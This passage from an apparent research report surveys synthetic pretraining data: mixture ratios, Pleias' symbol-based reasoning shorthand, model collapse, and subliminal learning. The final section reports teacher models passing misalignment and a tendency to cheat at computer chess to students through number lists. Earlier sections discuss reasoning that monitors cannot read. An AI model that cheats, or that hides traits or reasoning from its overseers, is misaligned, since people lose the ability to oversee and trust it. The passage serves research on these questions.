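This term approximates the KL divergence between the training text and the test text. The first logarithm adds a penalty as human pages disappear from the mixture, and the second adds one when rewrites are scarce. The constants ρₙ and ρₛ measure how well each kind of text can replace the other. If both were zero, the best share of rewrites would be λₛ/(λₙ + λₛ), or one third when λₙ is twice λₛ. Roberts and colleagues also add a penalty for the compute used in rewriting. That penalty matters less for a large model, which is partly why the best share rose from under 10% in small runs to 32% in the largest.

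The best share of synthetic text depends heavily on what the developer wants the model to do. In the same experiments, the fitted optimum levels off at 32% for predicting general web text and 77% for answering exam-style questions, and it reaches 100% for mathematics and code. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues measured benchmark scores instead of loss in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), and found the best results at 60% to 80% synthetic. A developer who tunes a corpus for benchmarks therefore has a reason to use much more synthetic text than gives the best fit to human language.

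Niklaus and colleagues separately varied the rewriting prompt, the model that did the rewriting and the source pages. They had models turn web pages into mathematics problems, lists of frequently asked questions, tables or tutorials, and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens each time. For every format, replacing half of the synthetic text with good web pages improved the average benchmark score. The score rose most for tutorials, from 12.3 to 14.3, and barely rose for mathematics problems, from 15.2 to 15.3. A model trained on DCLM, the best ordinary web corpus in the study, scored 13.8.

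Most of the gain from adding web pages was on tests of everyday common sense. In one of these, HellaSwag, a model must pick the most plausible continuation of an ordinary scene. The table format scored 7.7 on it and DCLM 9.3, although tables did far better on reading comprehension. The table format's lower score makes sense if people convey common sense mostly in passing, in stories and complaints. A table of the key facts in a story about a picnic would probably leave out that the grass was wet and everyone sat on their coats.

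The quality of the human-written half also matters. *DataOrchestra* (2026) describes two other rewriting methods that did poorly on their own. Both beat plain web text when half the data was raw pages and a quality filter had selected the best of both halves. When pages were chosen at random, the benefit was unreliable.

### Models raised entirely on generated text

The French company Pleias went furthest. It trained a family of small models on nothing but generated text, using a corpus called SYNTH that contains almost 80 billion tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how Pleias built the corpus:

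1. It collected 58,698 Wikipedia articles, mostly from a list of vital topics that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain, and cut them into passages.
2. A model wrote 100 questions about each passage. Random instructions varied the type of question, its difficulty, its style, its language and the kind of person asking.
3. A second model received the question, the passage and a related passage, and wrote some reasoning followed by an answer.
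4. Other models produced arithmetic problems, editing tasks, creative writing and questions with sources attached.

In the third step, the model already has the answer. According to *SYNTH* (2025), the company's announcement of the corpus, the model writes the reasoning as though it did not. Starting from the answer keeps the facts close to Wikipedia, but it also means the reasoning in the corpus is a reconstruction rather than a record of how anyone reached the answer.

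The models have between 56 million and 13 billion parameters, and Pleias gave them no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They can hold a conversation and answer questions in ordinary language. The version with 600 million parameters beat two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after Pleias had fine-tuned those two to answer such questions. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, however, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 10.0, below models trained on DCLM and on good pages from FineWeb (11.8). These tests used plain text completion, which probably puts a corpus of questions and answers at a disadvantage. The Pleias models were also weak on tests of broad knowledge of the web, as one would expect from the small set of seeds.

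The most unusual part is the reasoning, which Pleias had the generator write in a shorthand of clipped phrases and symbols because it did not want its models to reason in prose. According to the model card, Pleias' *Baguettotron*, an arrow means that one thing follows from another, a filled circle marks a confident claim, an empty circle marks a guess, and a tick means that several sources agree. Many of these symbols are single tokens, so the model can write a step of reasoning in one or two tokens.

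Anyone with the key can read the shorthand, and the symbols carry some information. Pleias compared answers whose reasoning contained mostly confident symbols with those whose reasoning contained mostly uncertain ones. In the largest model, Wikipedia supported 50% of the statements in the confident group and 41% in the uncertain group. In the smallest model, the figure was 17% for both, so the symbols didn't indicate which answers were better supported. The reasoning also affects some answers and not others. When Pleias retrained the 600-million-parameter model without reasoning in its data, scores fell by 10 points on questions about nuclear science and by 9 on a test of truthfulness, but recall of facts hardly changed.

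These models learned an artificial way of reasoning from their pretraining data alone, without first slipping into private marks like the forgetful solver at Levy and colleagues' whiteboard. The natural language prior depends on examples of people using words in their usual way, and a developer can replace the examples that look like reasoning. Pleias published the key to its notation, but outsiders would find a similar notation harder to read if its developer kept the key private.

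### What generated text leaves out

Some variety disappears because of how developers draw text from a model. Kang and colleagues used two common settings, a temperature of 0.7 and a "top-p" of 0.95. The temperature makes likely tokens more likely by raising each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Top-p then keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes to reach 95%. Suppose a model has perfectly learned the earlier split between "a cup of tea" (90%) and "a cup of coffee" (10%). The temperature raises "tea" to about 96%, which is already over 95%, so top-p removes "coffee" and a model trained on the output would never see "a cup of coffee".

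Variety shrinks even without such settings. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave models the opening of a Wikipedia or news article, or the title of a question from a forum where people explain things simply, and had them write the rest at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. They compared the results with the human originals on reading difficulty and four measures of grammar. Text from Llama models had a narrower spread in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The human text had a long tail of unusually complex cases in 12 of them, and in nine of those the tail was smaller in the model text. Mistral models mostly showed the same pattern. Some of the models are now old, and continuing an article is closer to composing than to rephrasing. Rephrasing should preserve more of the variation because the model works from a source page.

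The range of opinions narrows as well. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua spent a month trying to imitate Reddit users with generated comments. In one real post, a user asked whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives. A model gave a balanced answer, and with a more elaborate prompt it took a side, but it kept giving much the same reasons. Real users mocked the question, answered in quite different emotional tones, or argued that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

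Wu and Khatua also measured how predictable the comments were to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B by averaging the log-probability it gave each token. Comments by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell in the same narrow, highly predictable band as Qwen's own. Human comments spanned a much wider range, most of it less predictable. Wu and Khatua used the same method to train one model to imitate 10,000 synthetic comments and another to imitate about 10,000 real ones. Only the model trained on synthetic comments clearly improved.

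They see this as a sign of the convergence that the Platonic representation hypothesis describes. A simpler explanation is that both companies trained their models to be polite, balanced assistants. The comparison covers only two models and one website, so it can't show which explanation is right. Under either one, a developer would not recover the missing comments just by adding a second chatbot as a generator.

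Repetition can be much cruder than this. Niklaus and colleagues examined 10,000 mathematics problems generated by each of several small models. Of the outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same word, "Problem:". SmolLM2, a model from Hugging Face, produced 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen's. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still performed better, so variety mattered more than complete solutions, at least in this case.

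Asking for different styles doesn't bring back rare topics. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports that repeated rewrites of a document vary in style but return to similar topics, because the generator determines their focus. Naming a particular topic or entity in the prompt broadens the coverage, though in one method that did this, the style became uniform. Pleias had to make similar choices about content by hand. It used only the introductions of about 40,000 less important articles, so the rest of what volunteers had written in them never reached the models.

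### Plainer language or one model's habits

The hopeful view is that synthetic text is still human language, and often better written. Models that rewrite text turn fragments into sentences and spell out steps, which is what a person reading a chain of thought needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that human meanings can pass from one model to the next. This has some support from experiments in which the model that generated the text had learned almost entirely from the same human-written pages as the final model.

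Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web pages, used 1,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it to follow rewriting prompts, and had it rewrite the same pages. Models with up to 3 billion parameters predicted human text better when trained on a mixture of pages and rewrites than when trained repeatedly on the pages alone. In the longest runs, the best mixture for the 3-billion-parameter model was 71% synthetic. Adding rewrites reduced the share of human writing but not the amount, which suggests that the amount matters more for predicting human text.

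A similar test of composition gave a more mixed result. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, trained a model to write one web page when given a related one, so that a page about a research paper might lead to a blog post on the same work. Adding the new pages reduced perplexity on other web text from 5.74 to 5.21 in a 200-billion-token run. A model trained on twenty times as many real pages reached 4.72. The new pages therefore gave about half the improvement that real ones did, and less than a third in runs of a trillion tokens. Text composed by a model that is well grounded in human writing can preserve human usage, but it isn't a full substitute for additional human writing.

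Training on model-written text may also make models harder to understand. Thousands of human writers each guess what their readers know and choose an example, a joke or a warning to suit. A model that generates text uses a much smaller set of patterns, whatever the subject. Another model trained on that text might reason in stock phrases that are easy to read but reveal little. If most worked solutions in a corpus open in the same way, the trained model will use that opening whether or not it has understood the problem. Tests that measure only whether a user can follow the text would score such reasoning highly.

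Models don't always write plainly, either. Ju and colleagues found that Llama's continuations of Wikipedia articles were harder to read than the originals, while its answers to the forum questions were easier.

These experiments didn't test either reading directly. Kang and colleagues measured loss, and Niklaus and colleagues measured benchmark scores. Nobody checked whether people could follow the models' reasoning, or whether that reasoning reflected how the models reached their answers. The hopeful reading seems better supported for rephrased text in a corpus that is still mostly human, because such models predict human language at least as well as before. It is weaker for composed text, for corpora that are nearly all synthetic, and for disagreement, mockery and local knowledge, which barely affect average results on tidy test texts. Roberts and colleagues found that models trained with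 32% rewrites predicted posts from Twitter and 4chan better than models trained with none, but the human-written pages in their training data were educational, which prepare a model poorly for predicting 4chan posts.

### Control over what a model learns

In 2024, when large synthetic corpora were still new, some people saw them as good news for safety. Nobody knows everything in a web corpus, but a developer who generates the text can decide what to include. They argued that if no document explained how to make a certain weapon, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) could not extract that knowledge. In their view, developers could also add examples of good conduct in every kind of situation, and even teach a model small falsehoods about the world so that any attempt at deception would be easy to catch.

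Pleias has since shown that some of this works for facts, at a small scale. It asked its largest model about 600 subjects whose articles it had left out of the seeds. The model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the seeds and 7% for a similar model trained on the web. But when it did answer, 62% of the statements that could be checked were correct. It had presumably learned from neighbouring articles or guessed well, so leaving out the article on a subject doesn't reliably stop a model from answering correctly about it. Pleias also had to teach the models when not to give a direct answer, by making a fifth of the training questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Models trained on web text may learn some of this caution from the way people write.

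In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) raises a practical objection to composing corpora from scratch. Nobody can list everything a model should know, and these corpora miss abilities that users take for granted. Microsoft's Phi models made textbook-style training well known, but later versions went back to mixing in web data. Tramel recommends rephrasing web text instead, which scales to trillions of tokens. Rephrasing gives up much of the control over what the corpus contains, since its contents then come from whatever people published.

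Controlling synthetic text also takes work that developers often skip. The K2-Horizon developers left most of theirs unchecked, and even checking may miss traits that a generator passes on, because no reader could spot them in the text. When developers do control the text, they can help or harm legibility. Pleias could have filled its corpus with reasoning in full English sentences, but chose shorthand because it let a small model fit more steps into a limited space.

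## Model collapse under repeated training on model output

In most of the experiments so far, text passed through a generator only once. But a model trained on generated text can also generate training text for a later model. Alibaba's models, NVIDIA's rewritten web pages and Motif 3 already form a short chain like this. In a longer chain, models have more chances to learn earlier models' mistakes as normal usage. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the degradation that can result. The grounding argument depends on human meanings surviving the whole chain, so model collapse could undermine it.

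### A loop that loses variety

Researchers usually study a simplified loop in which they train a model on real data, use it to generate a new dataset, train the next model on that dataset, and repeat. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), published in *Nature*, made the problem widely known. It divides collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

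Model collapse can come from three sources of error: a finite sample misses part of the distribution it was drawn from, a network may be unable to represent the data, and training may not find the best fit. Finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse, as the simplest case shows.

Suppose the data are numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance σ². The "model" is just an estimate of the mean and an estimate of the variance. Each generation draws n numbers from the previous model and refits both by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the sample most probable. For the variance, that gives

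σ̂² = (1/n) · Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the sample's own average. The numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so this estimate is slightly too small. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n)σ². The next generation starts from the smaller variance and loses the same fraction again, leaving an expected (1 − 1/n)ᵏσ² after k generations. With n = 100 and k = 100, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original variance. The mean also wanders, because each generation adds a random error of its own.

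Most runs end up below the 37% average, because a few runs that keep much more variance pull it up. A typical run keeps about 13% of its variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, so the expected variance no longer shrinks. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1, because the changes multiply. If the variance rises by half in one generation and falls by half in the next, the average change is zero, but the variance ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original value. With the correction, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations of 100 samples. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that uncorrected estimates make the collapse worse.

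Larger samples greatly slow the loss of variance. With a million numbers per generation, 99.99% of the expected variance is left after 100 generations. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proves that the variance need not vanish if each sample is sufficiently larger than the last. Small samples still matter for language models, even though they train on trillions of tokens. The relevant sample for an unusual word or an obscure fact is only the handful of passages that mention it.

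### Why rare events vanish first

Shumailov and colleagues also analyse a model that copies the frequencies in its sample exactly. Suppose a word makes up one in every 10,000 words, and each generation samples 10,000 words. The chance that the first sample doesn't contain the word is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model fitted to a sample without the word gives it a probability of zero, so it can't reappear in later generations. The chance that the word is gone after two generations is about 53%.

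Common outcomes last much longer. In the earlier example of tea (90%) and coffee (10%), a sample of 10,000 cups would practically never leave out coffee. Its share would drift until one of the two drinks disappeared, which would take about 6,500 generations on average, according to a formula that biologists use for competing gene variants. The chance that coffee is the drink that remains equals its original share, 10%.

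Real networks don't lose rare words as easily, because they give every token some probability and can learn about a rare word from similar ones. But sampling settings such as top-p remove rare words much faster than chance would.

### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next generation. They ran the experiment five times, each with nine generations after the first model.

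Fine-tuning OPT-125m on real Wikipedia text had cut its perplexity from 115 to an average of 34. When later generations were trained without any real text, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points, but the models still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse.

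The sample outputs look worse than the scores suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled facts about Revival architecture, while the ninth generation soon turned to black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Discouraging repetition made the results worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original setup.

The first model, trained on real text, also scored how predictable the later models' output was. Most of the output became increasingly predictable, but a growing minority of sequences were ones the first model would almost never have produced. The later models therefore wrote more conventional text and also made new errors.

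The experiment probably overstates the speed of collapse because its models generated text by beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and picks the most probable, so it discards variety at every step. The experiment may understate the problem in another way, because every generation started from a model already pretrained on a large corpus. *Why language models collapse when trained on recursively generated text* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports a more complete failure. The models in that study wrote less grammatically and repeated common tokens from the original corpus. Eventually, even after fine-tuning on real data, they did no better than a network that started from random weights.

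In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied the same loop with images. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, after mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. They used photographs of faces and images of handwritten digits, and measured how realistic the generated images were and how much of the real images' variety they covered.

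When each generation trained only on the previous one's images, both measures fell. Faint cross-hatching in the first model's faces grew stronger with every generation. By the tenth generation, the digits were illegible. Alemohammad and colleagues then made the models favour typical images, as developers often do to improve quality. The digits stayed realistic but lost variety even faster.

Keeping the original photographs in every training set only slowed the decline. Adding enough new photographs each time stopped it, and the final quality then did not depend on the first model. This counts against the common claim that collapse is irreversible. Xie and Hu (2026), for example, call recovery "nearly impossible" in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. That may be true if nobody interrupts the loop, but a developer who still has human text or can collect more can train a new model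 on it.

### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

Developers rarely discard all their human text when they use a model to generate more data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping the original data. They pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each new model then generated another dataset of the same size. In one version of the experiment this dataset replaced the previous data, and in the other it was added to the real data and everything generated since.

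When each model's output replaced the earlier training data, cross-entropy on held-out stories rose for every model size. By the eighth generation, a 125-million-parameter model was producing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the output was added to the earlier data instead, cross-entropy stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gave the models more training data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran another test in which the replacement datasets grew just as large but contained only synthetic text. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

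They explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation fits the relationship, uses it to produce T new data points with fresh noise, and passes them on. If the new points replace the old ones, every generation adds the same amount of error. Ott gives the exact expected total after n generations as

n · σ²d / (T − d − 1)

where d is the number of quantities to estimate and σ² is now the variance of the noise. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data in generation i. Its noise therefore moves the estimate only 1/i as far, and the squared error it adds is about 1/i² as large. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. However long the loop runs, the error stays below roughly 1.64 times that of the first model, provided T is large compared with d.

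| Training data in generation i | Error added, relative to the first generation | Total after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| T new synthetic points | 1 | 100 |
| i × T new synthetic points | 1/i | 5.2 |
| the T real points and all synthetic points so far | 1/i² | 1.63 |

By the hundredth generation of the accumulating loop, only 1% of the data is real, but the amount of real data has not changed and the error has grown by less than two thirds. This result is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that the amount of human text matters more than its share, at least for accuracy.

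The experiments less firmly support the claim that keeping real data alongside synthetic data prevents collapse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" text in the language experiment was itself synthetic, and the result is little evidence about whether keeping human-written text helps. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models on photographs of celebrities, accumulating data slowed the damage but didn't stop it. The later models still generated both men and women but no longer seemed to add glasses and other accessories. Alemohammad and colleagues had also seen image quality decline even though they kept the real photographs and a growing pool of synthetic ones.

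No developer can train on an ever-growing pool forever. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) think it more realistic to assume that developers train each model on a limited sample from the pool. The amount of original human text in the sample then falls as its share of the pool falls, unless people keep writing more. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), earlier work on this setup found that the error still levels off.

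### Why researchers disagree about collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Dohmatob and colleagues, seems to contradict this. According to the summary by Luo, Huang and colleagues in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), it found that collapse can persist unless the synthetic fraction of the data shrinks to zero. Even with a small synthetic fraction, adding more data can eventually stop helping.

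The theory assumes that synthetic data differ from real data by a fixed amount. If 1% of the measurements in a survey of people's heights come from a faulty ruler that adds 10 centimetres, measuring more people reduces the random error, but the average settles 0.1 centimetres too high. In the accumulating regression, by contrast, each generation's new errors are random and don't all shift the estimate in the same direction.

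But the two results are similar in that more data stops helping in both. After 100 generations, the accumulating model has trained on 100 times as much data as the first model, yet its error is larger. If all that data had been real, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of the first model's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't call this collapse because, in their theory, collapse means that error grows without limit.

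Other definitions are stricter. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating the problem, which keeps error bounded, from preventing it, which keeps later models at least as good as the first. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, and counts the first as collapsed if its error is much larger.

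| What counts as a failure | Stated by | Result for the accumulating regression |
|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | no failure |
| Later models are worse than the first | *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* | failure |
| Error is much larger than with as much natural data | Wu and colleagues | failure |

Even for a bell curve, whether repeated training causes collapse depends on how collapse is measured. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the original distribution and the latest model grows without limit, while Ott proves that in any single run this distance almost certainly settles at a finite value. Both results hold because a few runs drift so far from the original that they keep raising the average. Even when the distance settles, the variance falls to zero and the data lose their variety, unless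 the sample size grows fast enough.

For a developer deciding whether to generate more text, the relevant comparison is usually with training on the data already available, since more human text might be better but impossible to get. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on too much accumulated synthetic data can do worse than one trained only on the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found no such penalty in their language experiment, so the penalty probably depends on how good the generator is and how much of its output the developer uses.

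None of these definitions of model collapse includes legibility, so whether a model has collapsed doesn't determine whether people can understand what it writes.

### Checking the text before training on it

Developers often filter synthetic text, which adds information from outside the loop. In October 2025, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed what happens when a verifier, either a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each example. They used linear regression again. The verifier has a rough idea θ꜀ of the true relationship and accepts an output y for an input x if

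|y − x·θ꜀| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ꜀

This means y must be close enough to the value the verifier predicts. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter, and σ꜀ allows for noise.

Filtering removes some of the random error, so the model can improve at first. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. Its digits ended up looking about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. When they retrained it without the filter, the digits got much worse.

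In theory, though, the model eventually converges to θ꜀, whatever the true value is. A stricter verifier changes only how fast it gets there. If θ꜀ is slightly wrong, the early gains level off and can reverse. Experiments with the image model and with SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned to summarise news articles, were consistent with this.

The choice of verifier therefore matters for legibility. A verifier that rejects text people can't follow should make the loop favour readable text, but one that checks only whether answers are correct doesn't favour readable reasoning. A verifier that favours a narrow range of text could also bring back the loss of variety that filtering was supposed to prevent. Yi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which always keeping the highest-scoring outputs reduces a model's output to whatever scores best.

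Luo and colleagues found that training a model on practice questions it wrote itself can make it worse at some skills, even when a stronger model checks and corrects the answers. After fine-tuning on such data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got better at some kinds of school mathematics where it was already strong, such as problems about money, but worse at some where it was weak, including algebra and scheduling. They think this happens because a model left to choose its own questions mostly writes questions about what it can already do.

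The loss does not always show in overall scores. On four reasoning tests, a standard method of this kind raised the average score of the small model Qwen-3-4B from 71.1 to 71.5, slightly below the 71.9 it reached after training on human data. Using the same verifier, Luo and colleagues raised the average to 72.9 by directing the model to write questions about its weaknesses and keeping the ones where its own answers disagreed moderately. So the choice of questions matters as well as the checking.

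### Several models learning from one another

Most of this theory covers a single model trained on its own output. But the web contains text from many models, and their developers can also train on data that others don't have. Vu and colleagues model several companies that share some public data, keep some private data, and publish text generated by their models. Each company then trains on a mixture of its original data and everyone's generated text.

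In this setting, synthetic text can spread human knowledge. If only one company has good medical records, its model's output can pass on some of the information in them to other companies' models. But this also makes the models more alike, which is another possible reason, besides similar training as polite assistants, why the Reddit comments that Wu and Khatua generated with two companies' models were so similar.

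Wu and colleagues ask which patterns of learning lead to collapse. They draw a network with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. The network can also include stable sources, which never change, such as a supply of natural data. In one example, a model that trains only on its own output collapses. A second, which trains on both the first model's output and a stable source, also collapses. A third trains only on the output of a model that learns from stable sources, and it doesn't collapse.

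The third case resembles Brown-Cohen and colleagues' argument that human meanings can pass from one model to the next. An indirect connection to human text can be enough, but the argument depends on the whole chain, and including some human text doesn't suffice if another part of the mixture comes from a loop with no outside source. The theorems cover fairly simple statistical models all trained to learn the same thing, so they don't show how much text from such a loop would damage a large language model.

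### Would a collapsed model be harder to understand?

Collapse makes a model's output narrower and poorer, but the output can still be understandable. In later generations of the Wikipedia experiment, most of the output became more predictable to a model trained on human text. The list of jackrabbits is useless as a continuation, but every phrase in it is ordinary English. If a model developed a private language, its text would become less predictable to an outside model, while the model using the language would still get the right answers.

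The garbled minority of the output doesn't look like a private language either, since there is no sign that a word like "possibilitant" helps the model do anything. The danger for monitoring is reasoning that works for the model but that people can't follow. A collapsed model mostly loses its ability along with its readable text, so developers would have strong reasons not to release it even if they didn't care about legibility.

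Mild collapse is more worrying, because a model could remain useful while losing what was rare. The celebrity faces still showed the difference between men and women but no longer had glasses. A language model might similarly keep a general idea of unfairness and lose the narrower idea of a conflict of interest. Its reasoning would still be in plain English, but if an official had awarded a contract to a relative, a reader might learn only that the choice "may not be ideal". Some behaviour that monitors look for, such as sabotage, is also rare in ordinary text, though developers could deliberately add examples to the training data.

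Narrower models might be easier to study in some ways, because a model that makes fewer distinctions could have fewer features to label. But its explanations might be stock phrases that reveal little. Each one would seem fine, and researchers would see what was missing only by comparing many of them, as with the digits that stayed realistic but all looked alike.

None of these collapse experiments tested whether people could follow a model's reasoning or searched its activations for human concepts. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that their collapsed models had no advantage over random networks, even after fine-tuning on real data. This suggests that the models had lost useful internal representations as well as good writing habits. It doesn't show which concepts disappeared or whether strange ones replaced them.

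Ott suggests that a related process, which Ott calls "context collapse", could affect reasoning without any retraining. As a model adds to a long chain of thought, the text it is working from may get worse. This could happen even in a model trained entirely on human writing, so muddled reasoning in a new model would not be enough to show that its training data is to blame.

Researchers could test whether collapse makes models harder to understand by repeating the comparison between replacing earlier data with model output and accumulating both. They would start from human text and use models large enough to reason. At each generation, they could check whether people can follow the models' reasoning and use probes to look for common and rare concepts. If collapse mainly removes concepts, the probes for rare concepts should fail first, and the models should begin to fail tasks that depend on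 those concepts at the same time. If the models still solved those tasks when the probes failed and people couldn't follow the reasoning, that would be evidence that something less human had replaced the concepts.

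## Signals in model-generated data that readers cannot see

Model-generated data can contain signals that no reader would find, whereas a reader who compares enough samples can notice what collapse has removed from a model's text. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026. This matters for grounding because developers who train a model on readable text usually assume that reading the text is a good way to find out what it teaches.

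### Learning to love owls from numbers

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers. The student is a copy of the same model without the instruction about owls.
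4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

A typical answer in the training data reads "654, 823, 571, 298, 436". *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original results. Student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Program code and written-out mathematical reasoning could also transmit traits. Teachers that had been made broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

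Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Training on any list of numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so later studies usually compare the student with a second one trained on numbers from a teacher given no special instruction.

A favourite animal is a very simple trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried harder ones on larger Qwen models:

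| Trait | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | answers to ordinary instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | lists of numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% with male names |
| Trying to cheat at computer chess | lists of numbers | nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

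In the last two rows, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain much more information than the one token the teacher chose. The student also picked up the French habit from chosen tokens alone, but this took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and it answered in French at most 17% of the time.

### Why the same starting weights matter

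Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with weights θ₀, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On some input x, such as the start of a list of numbers, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the table of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

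δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η sets the size of the step. The dot product of the two changes is positive if they point in broadly the same direction:

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher's change came from one step of training to prefer owls, Δ is the direction in which that preference increases fastest, so any small step whose dot product with Δ is positive also increases it.

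A network with only two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its preference for owls is a + b, and its output on a number task is a − b/2. A teacher and a student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both of its weights to 0.1, so its preference becomes 0.2 and its number output becomes 0.05. The student trains only on that number output, and gradient descent adjusts its weights until it also produces 0.05, at a = 0.04 and b = −0.02. Its preference for owls is now 0.02, a tenth of the teacher's, although nobody trained it on owls.

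The same calculation shows why the effect usually fails between unrelated models. In a second network, liking for owls might still be a + b while the number output is b/2 − a. Training it to match the teacher's 0.05 then moves a to −0.04 and b to 0.02, so liking for owls falls by 0.02. The link between owls and numbers is an accident of one network's weights, so in a network with other weights, the same data are as likely to reduce liking for owls as to increase it.

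*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers one small step from a shared starting point. Real training takes thousands of steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the argument holds over a full training run. They used a small image classifier with ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained one copy, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits. They trained another copy, the student, from the same starting weights to match the teacher's three spare outputs, using only images of random noise.

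The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The training steps pointed only very slightly towards digit recognition, and about a fifth of them didn't point that way. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs just as well. So a tiny bias, repeated over many steps, was enough to teach the task.

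### What carries the signal in language models

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace much of the effect to a single direction in the activations. They measured the average shift in the teacher's activations caused by an instruction such as "You love cats". Adding this shift, a "steering vector", to a copy of the model without the instruction makes it behave as though it had received the instruction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they left the vector in place, fine-tuning gave students a closely matching shift, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

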